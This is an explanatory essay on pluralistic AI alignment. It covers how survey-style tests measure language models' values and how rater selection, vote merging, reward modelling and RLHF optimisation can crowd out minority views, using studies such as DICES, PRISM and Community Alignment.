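Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to rate a statement from 1 to 5. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how models respond when they are not forced to choose an option. It used the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that asks people whether they agree with 62 political statements and offers no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that had given models this test, ten had pressed them to choose. Without that pressure, four of the ten models tested never picked a valid option, and even the model that did so most often failed to on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no valid option, 63% argued both sides, 22% argued one and only 6% were refusals. Arguing both sides resembles an Overton answer more than a position on a scale, and a survey with fixed options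 can't record it.

When the researchers did force a choice, small changes in wording could change the answer. GPT-3.5's response to the statement that sex outside marriage is usually immoral was to agree when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and to disagree when it asked for its "view". Its answers switched in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Changing the wording could move a model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Yet both models in this experiment stayed in the compass's left-wing, libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

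The format of a question also affects which values a model expresses. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to choose, but when the researchers added a "no preference" option, it took that option every time. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that agree/disagree scales may encourage agreement whatever the statement. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models give more socially desirable answers to personality questions when the prompt reveals that the questions are a test.

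*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) is the main reply. It used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found that models were relatively consistent across paraphrases, across translations into four languages, and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. But the models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. This difference partly reconciles the two sides, because the Political Compass consists largely of controversial statements. It also makes the reply less reassuring, since the controversial topics are the ones where it matters whose values a model reflects.

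Wightman and colleagues tried only one wording of each question, so they rely on this reply. Their data support it for some models but not others. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five small open models everyday dilemmas and inferred each model's priorities in two ways: from the action it chose in a short answer, and from the order of its arguments in a longer one. The two results correlated only weakly, though alignment training modestly strengthened the correlation. However, small models may be less consistent than large commercial ones, and such different measures might agree poorly even if a model's priorities were steady.

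*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including three from the European study. It compared each model's answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with its replies to 1,440 questions, many of them concrete dilemmas that set one value against another. All ten models gave tradition and concern for people close by higher priority in their replies than in the questionnaire, by 0.78 and 0.64 points on a six-point scale. Nine gave conformity lower priority, and eight gave concern for all people and nature lower priority. The European survey includes a shorter version of the same questionnaire, so it may make models look less traditional than they are when giving advice, and exaggerate their distance from religious respondents. But people's priorities might also shift between a questionnaire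 and a real dilemma, and Zhang and colleagues had no human respondents for comparison.

A model can also match a country's average answers without resembling any actual citizen. Libovický had a small Mistral model reason before each answer and averaged many runs. Its answers then came about as close to the American average as one Western country's answers come to another's. When he took only the most probable reply, the same model's answers were further from Americans' than Germans' are from Iranians'. Even the version that matched well did not combine answers the way people do. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The links between the model's answers differed more from the American pattern than the patterns of any two of the human populations differed from each other.

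These findings do not show that survey tests are worthless, and Khan and colleagues do not claim that they do. Open-ended text also varies with wording, as the neutral articles in 16 languages showed, so dropping the multiple-choice format would not give a stable result. A model's exact position on a scale is weak evidence because it depends so much on the format. The finding that richer, better educated and less religious Europeans are closer to the models is better supported, because it held across most models and after checks for middle answers and random variation, but it still rests on one English wording per question. None of these studies compared the advice that models give in ordinary conversation with the advice that different groups within one country would want, so it is still unknown how far the pattern applies to a reply about a mother and a care home.

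## How does training let majority views crowd out minority ones?

In the imagined country, 30% of people think the family should look after an elderly parent. Even if a developer recruited raters who mirrored the country perfectly, so that 30% of them thought so too, the finished chatbot might almost never recommend family care. The minority view can lose influence when a model writes the responses that raters choose between, when the developer merges the raters' judgements, when the reward model turns them into scores, and when training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. All of these effects can occur with representative raters, though an unrepresentative panel would make things worse.

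### The responses that raters see

Raters usually compare responses from a language model that answers the same request several times, with some randomness in its word choice. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether this gives raters enough variety.

They prepared three responses to each of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. Two responses leaned towards opposite values, and the third balanced them. Most requests tested one of two prominent divisions in the World Values Survey. The first is between traditional, religious values and secular, rational ones. The second is between "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. For example, a traditional response to someone struggling with a loss might mention the strength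 that faith gives, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the requests and picked a favourite from the three prepared responses and a fourth that Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, had written without special instructions. The researchers scored each choice of a prepared response as 1 if it was secular or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-minded, then averaged each person's scores on each division. In all five countries, people's averages clustered around 0.5, but many were well above or below it.

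The researchers put the same requests to 21 models, 20 times each, and had a judge based on GPT-4o compare the replies with the balanced response. In English, almost every model average fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two divisions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

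Because people cluster around the balanced point, many of the remaining 59% probably liked balanced responses and were not committed traditionalists. Individual scores are also noisy because each person saw only about seven requests per division. Even if everyone picked at random among the three prepared responses, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Chance therefore explains some of the variation among people, but it cannot explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

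Values missing from the available responses matter more for training. When the models wrote four responses to a request in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was survival-minded 30% of the time. If every request were equally likely to get a traditional response, 15% would mean that about one response in 25 was traditional. Changing the amount of randomness in the models' writing did not reliably help, because differently worded responses can express the same values.

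As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because once the set has one traditional response, a second becomes less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-minded response from 30% to 53%. The instruction mentions neither kind of response, so the models could evidently already write them.

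To test whether the extra variety helps a model learn, the researchers took requests from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and built three sets of responses: ordinary ones from one model, the original ones from 21 models, and deliberately varied ones from one model. A judge always picked the response closer to one chosen value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its picks. After training on either of the first two sets, the models expressed the chosen value better than the untrained models only about half the time, which is no better than chance. After training on the varied responses, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time, so asking one model for variety worked better than using ordinary responses from 21 models.

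In this test, a machine with a single, consistent preference both picked the responses and graded the results. The test shows that a model can learn a minority's preference if the options include it, but not that it would still learn that preference from data where most raters disagree with it. Even the varied sets lacked a traditional response 40% of the time. The method also depends on what the model treats as diverse, so a view it rarely associates with elder care may still be left out.

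Zhang and colleagues then collected Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They used the new method for most of the responses. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same responses, so developers can see where people disagree. The median participant made 67 comparisons, so developers can also study individual preferences.

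### Merging the raters' judgements

Even if raters do see a response that recommends family care, they will disagree about it, and the developer has to decide what to record. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each comparison and discard the minority's votes as noise. This exaggerates the majority before any model is trained. If three random people from the imagined country judge each pair of responses, at least two of them will favour independence 78% of the time, so a 70/30 split of opinion enters the data as 78/22. With eleven raters per pair, it enters as 92/8.

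Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared majority voting with the alternatives. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online platform. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different responses, and their scores differed about 85% of the time.

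The requests all concerned gender, and some were openly hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The responses came from a small model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Raters might well disagree less, or in different ways, about ordinary advice.

Some of the disagreement followed group lines. After allowing for other traits, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for toxicity and 21% lower odds for stereotyping. Conservatives had 28% higher odds than liberals of rating a response as more sensitive and 27% higher odds of rating it as more emotionally aware. Black participants had 58% and 44% higher odds than white participants on the same two ratings. Odds make these gaps sound larger than they are. If half of women called a response toxic,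 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did. Each trait also mattered for only some ratings. For example, neither politics nor ethnicity made a clear difference to toxicity ratings.

Raters in the same group often disagreed about what was toxic. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. A developer who wanted to train a model on "what women find toxic" would therefore have no single view to use.

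Ali and colleagues trained seven small models on separate groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on liberals' ratings produced more emotional awareness than training on conservatives' (by 0.049), and training on white participants' ratings produced more than training on Black participants' (by 0.046). But another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores for emotional awareness may reflect standards closer to those of liberal and white raters. Two human experts agreed with it 85% of the time on a sample of its scores, but this can't show which group's standards the scores reflect.

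Ali and colleagues then trained the models on toxicity ratings merged in five different ways. The table shows what each method would record if, for example, two raters disagreed that a response was toxic (2 on the scale) and one strongly agreed (5). The last column gives the average fall in toxicity they measured after training, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Record of the ratings 2, 2 and 5 | Fall in toxicity |
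|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 2 and 5 | 0.242 |
| Average | 3 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 0.158 |
| One rater only | 2 or 5 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous cases only | Nothing | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since a model can learn more from three ratings per response than from one. Using only the unanimous cases did poorly, and much of that is probably because they made up only about 15% of the total. But averaging, which also leaves one number per response, did almost as well as keeping every rating, most likely because one person's strong objection changes an average even when it doesn't change a majority vote. In a related test, training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than training on the same ratings converted to yes or no.

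The lesson for minorities is more limited than the 53% figure suggests. Most people would welcome a fall in toxicity, and a minority's objections helped to achieve it. On elder care, the two sides want different answers, so they share no such goal. An average could take account of the raters who favour family care and still give the majority's answer the higher score.

### What the reward model learns

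The standard reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response *A* to response *B* depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*):

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = e^*r*(*A*) ÷ (e^*r*(*A*) + e^*r*(*B*)).

If 70% of raters prefer the response that recommends independence, the gap between the two responses' scores that best fits the data is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At this stage, no information about the minority's share is lost, because anyone who knows the gap can calculate the 70/30 split. If the developer had first replaced each group of three raters' choices with their majority vote, the gap would be about 1.29.

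The gap would also be 0.85 if everyone in the country leaned slightly towards independence and chose it seven times out of ten, so it does not show who disagreed or how strongly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as a rater's religion or family situation. They show that when hidden context causes the disagreement, a standard reward model ranks responses by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

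The answer with the highest Borda count may not be the one that serves people best. Suppose we could measure everyone's satisfaction with each answer from 0 to 1. The 70% slightly prefer independence, with satisfaction of 0.6 for independence and 0.5 for family care. The 30% strongly prefer family care, with satisfaction of 0.1 for independence and 0.9 for family care. Average satisfaction is then 0.45 with independence and 0.62 with family care. But if all raters choose the answer they prefer, independence wins 70% of the comparisons and gets the higher Borda count.

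However, the majority's favourite does not always win. Suppose a third response recommends that the mother stay in her own home with paid help, and the 70% majority splits. Now 40% of people rank independence first and this compromise second, while 30% rank the compromise first and independence second. The 30% who favour family care also put the compromise second. The compromise then wins 65% of its comparisons on average, independence 55% and family care 30%. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think it rewards blandness. For a minority, a compromise that takes some account of its view may be better than the majority's first choice, though a minority that wants its own view stated plainly will be disappointed.

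The mix of responses being compared also affects which one ranks first. Suppose raters compare the independence response with the family-care response and two slightly clumsier rewordings of the latter. All raters prefer the original family-care response to its rewordings, so it wins 77% of its comparisons on average, while independence wins 70%. Family care now ranks first, although no rater's views about parents have changed. In practice, near-copies probably help whatever view a model expresses by default, since most of its responses are variations on that view. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone must still decide which responses count as close.

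Real reward models must also score millions of responses with one set of internal settings, so what they learn from one comparison affects their scores elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one response below another even when every rater prefers it. The model gets a few comparisons wrong in order to fit the many others that point one way. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a preference which appears in few comparisons is at risk even if nobody opposes it.

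### What optimisation does with the scores

The developer next trains the chatbot to score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analysed where this leads. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) If the penalty has weight *β* and training reaches its ideal end point, then

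new odds of *A* to *B* = original odds × e^((*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)) ÷ *β*).

With the gap of 0.85, the last term is 7/3 raised to the power 1/*β*. If the original model was equally likely to recommend independence and family care, a weight of 1 gives odds of 7 to 3, the same as the split among raters, while a weight of 0.1 gives (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The table uses the formula to show how often the trained chatbot would recommend family care from other starting points, with raters split 70/30 throughout.

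| Original model (independence/family care) | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 70/30 | 16% | 7% | 0.009% |
| 96/4 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.0009% |

In the second row, a model that already matched the country perfectly would recommend family care only half as often after training on a perfectly representative panel with a weight of 1. This is because the majority's preference affects the result twice, once through the original model and once through the raters. The last row starts from a model that writes the minority's answer once in 25 times, like the models that rarely wrote traditional responses. Without any penalty, the chatbot would always give the majority's answer, even with a split of 51 to 49.

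Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the minority's preference all but disappears. They attribute it mainly to an original model that strongly favors one response, because a response that starts with almost no probability keeps almost none even when the reward model is perfect. They tested pairs of responses from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The original models often gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly split.

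Some of this imbalance comes from the length of the texts, not their values. A model builds a text word by word, so a long text is usually less probable than a short one, whatever it recommends. A model can also express the same view in many ways, so the probability of one exact text is not the probability of the view. The tests therefore confirm that the original model's bias carries over, but they don't measure how often a minority's opinion disappears.

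Xiao and colleagues also proposed a different penalty, which favors variety instead of closeness to the original model. In theory, it makes the chatbot's answers match the split among raters, whatever model the training starts from. When applied to all text, it ruined the smaller model's writing, probably because almost all possible strings of words are meaningless and the penalty encourages those too. A version limited to reasonably probable text worked better, reducing the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, compared with standard training.

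Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary training amplified majority views or reduced the variety of a model's responses. The OpenAI model that almost always approved of Joe Biden is a striking example. The 21 models in the Community Alignment study also gave a narrow range of answers, which fits this pattern. But the study did not compare them with their untrained versions, so the narrowness could also come from the text or example answers they learned from.

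This is compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training rarely changes a model's values. The paired responses in their standard datasets seldom differed in stance, so training had almost no difference in reward between values to amplify. Minority views may therefore be crowded out today more because they are missing from the responses raters compare than because of the final optimisation. If developers start to show raters more varied responses, the penalty weight will matter more, and a low weight could undo much of the benefit.

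### Does it at least serve people well on average?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether standard training at least maximizes people's average satisfaction, which might make the loss of a minority view acceptable. They divide the highest average satisfaction that any permitted model could achieve by the average that the trained model achieves. An alignment method's distortion is this ratio in the worst case. In the example where the 30% care much more than the 70%, a chatbot that always recommended independence would have a ratio of 0.62 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.4.

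Their raters do not always pick the response they like better. The chance that they do rises with the strength of the preference:

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (satisfaction with *A* − satisfaction with *B*))),

where *s* measures how consistently people choose. If *s* is 10, the lukewarm 70% pick independence only 73% of the time, while the 30% almost always pick family care. Independence then wins 51% of all comparisons instead of 70%. The strength of people's feelings does show up in the data, but in this case not by quite enough to change the winner.

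Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *s*/2, which is 5 when *s* is 10. Standard training without a penalty can guarantee at best about twice that distortion when *s* is large. With a limit on how far the chatbot may drift from the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with *s*. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a model whose responses hold up best in direct comparison with those of any rival model, without giving responses scores.

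*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, softens the result considerably. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) It shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses that raters compared and the responses that the original model tends to write. Without that mismatch, and with a cap on rewards, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. According to the paper's plain-language summary, a mismatch causes moderate loss unless it is extreme.

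This creates some tension with the Community Alignment study's remedy, since deliberately varied responses differ from the model's usual ones. The drawback is probably acceptable. If traditional responses went from 4% of the total to 15%, the mismatch would be less than fourfold, and Oko and colleagues' bound grows only with the logarithm of the mismatch. Their measure applies to exact texts, though, for which the mismatch could be larger. But if raters saw only the model's usual responses instead, no method could learn a preference for anything else.

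High average satisfaction does not protect a minority. If there are two responses and 70% of people prefer the one recommending independence, Nash learning without a penalty would produce that response every time. Its guarantee covers satisfaction across the whole population, which can be high even when the other 30% are badly served. Protecting the worst-off group requires a different rule.

Better data would help under any rule. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person produces the same data whether nobody in a country cares or two equal camps care intensely. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences. How long a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly she feels.

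### When a product needs one answer

A developer might reply that a chatbot should not preserve disagreement at all. This is clearly right when people disagree because some of them are wrong. If 30% of raters preferred a response with a dangerous dose of a medicine, nobody would want the chatbot to recommend that dose 30% of the time. Consistency has value even when nobody is wrong. Two sisters should not get opposite advice about their mother by chance, and a benefits office could hardly use a system that applied a different rule to each caller. For such products, a low penalty weight is an advantage because it leads the model to settle on one answer.

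But a product that needs one consistent answer can use one other than the majority's. The daughter and her sister would also receive consistent advice if the chatbot always set out both views, or always began by asking what their mother wants. Raters might well prefer such a response to one that gives only one side, as they preferred paid help at home in the example with three responses. Optimisation would then make it the standard answer, provided that raters were offered it and the developer kept the judgements that favoured it.

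The same penalty weight normally applies to every request. A weight low enough to remove a dangerous dose from the model's answers also removes family care, and one high enough to preserve the raters' split on family care also preserves their split on the dose. The developer therefore has to separate mistakes from differences in values, and a 70/30 split could reflect either. The raters' reasons would help to tell them apart, but most preference data record only which response won. Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons.

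## Whose judgements are collected, and do they represent their groups?

In the examples of training, the raters perfectly represented the imagined country. A real developer has to find such raters and decide what to ask them, and each way of asking misses something.

### Four ways to ask

A representative survey puts the same questions to a random sample of the population. It could show that 70% of the country favours independence and how that share varies between groups, but it covers only questions that somebody thought of in advance. Survey answers are also a poor guide to how people judge a chatbot's replies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how important they found qualities such as accuracy, creativity and reflecting their own values. The participants then talked to several chatbots and rated their reasons for preferring one.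 These ratings correlated only weakly with their survey answers.

Members of a rater panel judge actual responses, and the developer can recruit enough people from each group to compare the groups. The developer can train a reward model on their ratings, though these are often just scores without reasons. Payments to raters are modest. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £15,750 in total. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, paid $22.50 each to more than 600 raters of AI-generated images, or at least $14,300. Neither figure includes the recruitment platform's fees or the researchers' time.

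In a community workshop, a few members of one group discuss example replies with a moderator, so the developer hears their reasons. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) paid 44 participants $150 each. The total was only $6,600, but each participant received nearly seven times as much as each image rater. A sample of 44 people is also too small to show how common a view is.

An open consultation, which invites comments from anyone, is cheap and can turn up unexpected objections. But people choose whether to respond, so if a carers' association asks its members to write in, the number of comments in favour of family care depends more on how many members it reaches than on how common that view is in the country.

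### DICES and PRISM

Safety labelling usually relies on three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used far more raters to judge conversations in which people had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people remained. In the other part, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 of them. Raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a rater who answered "yes" to any question was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

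Google's safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and the raters' majority disagreed with them on 34%. The experts saw a problem where the majority did not in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. A diverse panel is therefore not necessarily more cautious than a company's own staff, at least if the developer follows the panel's majority.

A majority can also hide a split between groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Seventy percent of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters.

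Kirk and colleagues' dataset, PRISM, covers more people and topics but offers fewer direct comparisons, because participants chose their own topics and so rarely judged the same text. In late 2023, participants from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots, some about their values or controversial subjects. They scored up to four opening replies in each conversation from 1 to 100. The researchers sought at least 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States and matched them to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, though some imbalance remained.

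The researchers used the two national samples to simulate what happens when a panel picks one chatbot for everybody. Small panels were more likely to pick a worse chatbot. In the American sample, the choices of panels of 100 white people served the population, on average, at least as well as those of representative panels of 100, but they left non-white people worse off. No panel could have pleased everyone, because Americans preferred even the most popular chatbot's reply only 45% of the time when they saw it beside replies from three other chatbots picked at random.

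The chatbots in both datasets are obsolete, but researchers still use the human judgements. *SimBench* (2025) uses the 990 DICES conversations to test whether models can predict the answers of groups defined by country, age, gender or education. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trains a model on each DICES rater's labels to work out which safety rules that person seems to apply, and which of these a majority vote would suppress.

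*PluriHarms* (2026) objects that neither dataset seeks out the cases on which people disagree most. Rastogi and colleagues had already sought out such cases among images for DIVE, a successor to DICES. They chose 1,000 images, favouring those on which earlier raters had split most evenly, and showed them to 637 people from 30 groups of similar size, each defined by age, gender and ethnicity.

Few safety datasets yet report both where raters come from and traits such as age and gender. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate publications for such datasets and found eight.

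### Do demographics predict judgements?

Researchers disagree about whether raters' traits are worth recording. Those in favour can point to consistent differences. In DIVE, the probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a white one, and 0.503 for a rater from the youngest generation compared with one from the oldest. The first two gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful others would find an image. Saakyan and colleagues found that demographic traits improved the prediction of ratings in six of their eight datasets.

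The sceptics try to predict individual people's judgements. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans about whether online comments were toxic. Their program learned each rater's habits from that rater's own judgements. Adding components shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and randomly assigned groups worked just as well. For women's judgements, the program scored about 62 out of 100 with real groups, random groups or no groups. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members.

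Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, repeated the test with a newer language model and five datasets, including DICES. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it an identification number for the rater improved them much more, and adding the traits to the number didn't improve them further. Most of the benefit from traits came from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model was probably using the traits to recognise individuals. The traits barely helped it predict the ratings of people it had never seen.

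As in surveys of values, group differences can be real and still be of little help to a developer in predicting any one person's judgements. The traits that improved prediction in most of Saakyan and colleagues' datasets reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5%. Similarly, in Homan and colleagues' analysis of DICES, a model that included only the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%.

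Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain the apparent conflict by splitting each judgement into three parts:

judgement = average of all raters + effect of the rater's traits + personal remainder.

In DICES, no single trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation among people judging the same conversation, so nearly all of it was personal. But if these personal differences are independent and have variance σ², their average over *n* people has a variance of only σ²/*n*. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another would call a reply unsafe. The standard deviation from personal differences is about 50 percentage points for a single rater, much larger than the ten-point gap, but about 2.5 points for an average over 400 raters, which is small enough for the gap to be clear.

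Wang and colleagues then gave nine language models the raters' traits and told them to reason about how these might affect a judgement. Accuracy in predicting individual judgements hardly changed (58.7% without the traits, 58.8% with them), but the error in predicting what share of all raters would find a text offensive fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Some of that gain may come from the variety of the profiles rather than from knowledge of groups. Without the traits, a model tends to predict the same answer for every rater, and any set of varied profiles will spread its predictions out.

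Whether groups judge differently also depends on the subject. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that group traits influence judgements mainly on socially charged subjects and don't consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in a range of scenarios, and every demographic group was about equally inclined to choose actions showing a particular trait. A gap between Black and white raters on a remark about lynching is therefore no reason to expect a similar gap on care homes.

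How useful demographic information is to a developer therefore depends on what it is used for. Training usually pools many people's judgements, and omitting a group can shift the pooled result even if its members often disagree with each other. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) reports simulations in which recruiting extra raters from groups with distinctive judgements caught more of the safety problems that minority raters flag, without adding false alarms overall. But a developer trying to predict what the daughter would think of a reply would learn more from a few of her own earlier judgements than from her group.

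Language models are not yet a cheap substitute for a panel of human raters. Saakyan and colleagues found that the models could not reliably imitate raters from different cultural backgrounds, but could help identify items those raters would disagree on. A developer could use them to decide which items to pay human raters to judge.

### When a minority supplies twenty people

If a minority makes up 2% of a country, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about 20 of its members. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is

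1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For an evenly divided question, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the whole sample and 22 for the minority. If 12 of the 20 minority respondents favour family care, the true figure for the minority could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%, so the developer cannot tell which answer is more common in that group. Reducing the minority's margin to 5 points requires about 385 minority respondents, and a random sample would need more than 19,000 people to include that many.

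Collecting more ratings from the same 20 people does not solve this. If each judged 350 conversations, the developer would have 7,000 ratings, but they would still reflect the habits of 20 people. The lynching tree example has the same weakness. It compares 23 Black raters with 25 white raters, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points, rather than the 34 observed. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation from 350 as an illustration, and among that many, chance alone could produce a few gaps that wide. The history of lynching makes a real difference very likely, but its size is uncertain.

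The standard solution is oversampling, which means recruiting a small group in a larger proportion than its share of the population. The developer might interview 400 members of the minority and 600 other people, which cuts the minority's margin of error to about 5 points. If 60% of the minority and 30% of everyone else favour family care, the raw total is 42%, far too high for the country as a whole. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each answer by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each member of the minority counts as 0.02 ÷ 0.40 = 0.05 of a person and everyone else as 0.98 ÷ 0.60 = 1.63, so the estimate for the country falls to 30.6%. The national figure becomes slightly less precise, with a margin of 3.6 points instead of the 2.9 that a simple random sample of 1,000 would give.

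Reweighting helps much less when a group has too few people in the sample. If only 5 of the expected 20 people respond, each has to count as four people, and one person's change of mind shifts the group's estimate by 20 percentage points.

DICES and DIVE both oversample, but they distribute ratings differently. Each image in DIVE has about one rating from each of the 30 groups, so Rastogi and colleagues can compare groups across 1,000 images but cannot tell how the oldest Black women as a group see any one image. DICES covers fewer items, 350 conversations, but more than 20 people from each of its four main racial groups rated every conversation.

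Some groups remain too small to study. Homan and colleagues had ten Indigenous raters and four Middle Eastern or North African raters. They merged the latter four with three people who had chosen "other" or declined to answer, partly to protect their anonymity. They estimated that this combined group was 2.6 times as likely as white raters to withhold a "safe" rating, but nobody can tell whose views that estimate reflects.

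### Who is missing altogether

Weighting cannot make up for people whom recruiters never reach. PRISM's participants were English speakers who did paid studies on an online platform, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Only 46 of the 1,095 people who rated responses for Ali and colleagues were over 60. On the daughter's question, older people have the most at stake, since her mother may have to live with a chatbot's advice even if she never uses one.

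Language requirements exclude other people. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety test, required raters to have relevant work experience and be fully bilingual in English and the language they were judging. In places where fluent English mostly comes from long schooling, such a panel will contain few poor or rural speakers of the other language. Regional partners recruited volunteers for Pakistan, Bangladesh and Taiwan. Local partners may well reach people whom a commercial supplier would miss, but people need free time to volunteer.

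A panel can also include members of a group without the data showing it. Of the 173 raters for the 990 DICES conversations, 93 were from India, which makes this one of the larger collections of Indian safety judgements. The form let raters report their race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and sexual orientation, but did not ask about caste or religion. Since "South Asian" describes almost everyone in India, a panel of only upper-caste Hindus would have looked the same in the data as one that reflected the country.

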